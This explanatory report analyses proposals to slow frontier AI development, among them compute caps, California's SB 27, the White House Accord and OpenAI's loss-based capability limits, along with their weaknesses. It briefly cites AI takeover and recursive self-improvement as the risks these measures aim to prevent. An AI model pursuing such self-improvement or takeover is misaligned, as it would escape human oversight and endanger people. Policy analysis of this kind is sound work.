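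Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. Under Gan's assumptions, cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of compute at the start of an 18-month transition causes a similar delay of about nine months.

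The delay is limited because a cap set as a percentage of compute loosens as the company grows. If a lab's total compute doubles every six months, then after ten and a half months 19 percent of it will be as much as 64 percent was at the start. A regulator who wanted to hold research steady would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the limit as a number of chips. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

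### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill containing most of these instruments. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Under the bill, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they split their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

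*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on April 1, 2027. The first would cap the percentage of compute that a developer uses for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The second would impose a delay after the last change to a model's weights, during which the developer could test the model, train it further, sell it and use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research.

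The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the delay blank. Its effect depends almost entirely on those two numbers, so neither supporters nor opponents can know yet how strong it would be. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also set a minimum share of compute for safety or restrict the pace of progress in other ways.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their praise. They think it could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". Their main worry is that both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold may already outperform the larger, older models that a delay of several months would allow.

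Evidence from Anthropic supports the worry. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that company co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier. The bill's threshold is a tenth of that figure, and better methods could close the gap fairly soon.

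The timetable is the other large weakness. The bill requires independent verification of the compute reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator has no power to audit until then. Lifland and his co-authors all give median forecasts of 2027 for AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. If they are right, the audits would start after the period when they were most needed. Even the April start date for the cap is ambitious, because legislators don't begin work in earnest until January 4.

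For each day of each violation, a developer would face a civil fine of $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is more. The bill leaves this percentage blank as well. At $1 million a day, one violation lasting a full year would cost $365 million, less than 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion. A lab might reasonably pay that to stay ahead, so the fixed sum alone wouldn't make the cap binding.

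Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI support the bill, while another OpenAI employee, known as Roon, liked other parts of it but worried about capping a fraction of compute. Mowshowitz also endorses it, though he says that a year earlier he would have been too afraid of clumsy or excessive enforcement. He rejects the idea that such a law would protect the big labs from competition, because its restrictions would apply to them and not to anyone smaller.

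The federal government could still override California. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when SB 27 appeared.

### Amodei's principles and the White House Accord

In his November essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements:

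- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- they would have to submit to testing and auditing
- evaluators from outside would work inside them
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- governments would pace the frontier

None of these sets a minimum share for safety. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that he wants the law to require is the same kind of measure as SB 27's delay. Auditors and embedded evaluators would provide the monitoring that such a rule depends on, and Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. The outline is therefore strongest on what outsiders would see, but it lets each company decide how to divide its compute.

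The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar emphasis. President Trump signed it alongside the leaders of six companies, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the commitments create no legally binding rules for now, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

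The accord doesn't require signatories to devote any particular share of their compute to safety, so an auditor who found that one devoted 1 percent would have no breach to report. The accord could still be useful later, because a company with outside auditors and a board that reviews their findings already has much of what it needs to disclose how it divides its compute, and a government could set the required share.

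### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI would limit how capable models become instead of how much compute goes into improving them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits in November, measured by perplexity. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is, after the first stage of training, about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Stronger models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss.

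Under the proposal, labs wouldn't go past the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring what their models do. A lab at the limit would gain nothing by using more chips for training, but it could be allowed to continue sooner if it used them for monitoring. Each company would therefore have a commercial reason to find a safety share that worked, and no regulator would have to choose one.

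Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea on November 30. They said OpenAI's pause in training that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argued that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind. But Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs observed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Compared with the other instruments, OpenAI's proposal is still a voluntary pledge.

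The measure also has problems. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures the loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. This stops a model from memorising the test, but it also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from repeating the measurement. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing its loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But each lab tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at another.

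His more basic objection is that the loss doesn't measure anything a model learns later, in reinforcement learning, when the developer rewards it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 149 for o3, which also had roughly the same loss. A limit on pretraining alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Labs could also use the time at the limit to find better training methods.

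A limit of this kind would need frequent checks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a lab would take about eleven months to reach a limit set 0.02 below the current best model's loss, but at the new rate it would take under seven weeks, which is less than some outside reviews take.

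### Rivals abroad and competition law

Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would have less to copy if American labs were bound. This partly answers the usual objection that Chinese labs would gain. The type of rule affects how much they could still copy. Lifland points out that if a rule delays only large training runs, methods discovered during the delay can cause a sudden jump when it ends, and a foreign government can steal them before then. A cap on research compute also slows the discovery of methods, so it leaves less to steal.

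Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the objection is losing its political force anyway. He thinks the American lead is large enough, and AI progress alarming enough, that Congress or the president could act without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good rule by then, he expects them to use a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or two. Amodei would combine domestic limits with talks with China and continued export controls on chips. None of these replies shows that the US could slow down without losing ground to other countries. They suggest that a rule should slow research as well as training, that labs should improve security first, and that a long slowdown needs China's agreement.

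Domestic competition law is an obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three labs agreed to do less research or hold back better products, a prosecutor or a disappointed customer could argue that they had formed a cartel, whatever their reasons. A lab's lawyers might advise against such a pact even if a court would have approved it.

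The problem mostly disappears if a government sets the limit, because a company that obeys a law hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. This is another reason to prefer legislation to pledges. Labs can also act separately, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one they could adopt individually. Public, audited disclosures would let each lab see what the others were doing and respond without any promise between them, though lawyers would still want to know how much the labs had discussed beforehand. Labs that want a joint limit before a law exists would be safest asking the government for explicit permission.

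### When a weak minimum backfires

Even a well-meant safety rule can make a product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that work in turn. A creator builds a general AI model and brings it to a safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for, say, hospitals and brings it to a final level β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, their profits are

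Creator: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the creator's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company.

Suppose r is 4, the companies split the revenue equally and both costs are 1. Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety. Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 1.6, below the 2 it already reaches. This can make the product less safe, because the creator realises that if it adds nothing, the specialist will have to reach 1.6 alone. The creator would lose a little revenue but save its whole cost.

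| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Creator must reach 1.1, specialist 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe than no rule at all. The last row shows that suitable minimums for both companies raise safety and both profits, because each company can count on the other to do its part. The example fixes the split of revenue, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it in advance and find that weak rules for specialists backfire in a wide range of settings.

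The model is about product safety, so it doesn't predict the effect of a minimum share of compute. SB 27 also regulates the creators of the largest AI models, while the harm in the model comes from regulating only the companies that adapt them. But the bill does leave startups free to do what it forbids large developers to do. Lifland and colleagues worry that startups could use the newest frontier models for AI research without any delay or cap, and that the results would get back to the large developers. Laufer and colleagues' remedy suggests covering both groups, at least where a startup's research is substantial.

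### Gaming the target

Every instrument for enforcing a promised split relies on a measurable proxy for what people care about, and companies will try to satisfy the proxy. Leicht thinks input limits such as compute caps are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he also thinks they are fairly easy to game. They can also reward a company for doing what it already wanted to do. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Leicht notes that cynics would call this a natural choice for a company better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs.

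Leicht proposes using several instruments in sequence: limits on inputs, safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Lifland and colleagues' August plan likewise combines its compute floors with independent tests of capability, some kept private so that labs can't train for them. Suppose a lab reports that it has cut capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute, but its unreleased models keep improving as fast as before. Either the report is wrong or the lab has found much better methods. The regulator can lower the cap without knowing which, and a lab that expects this has less to gain from a misleading report.
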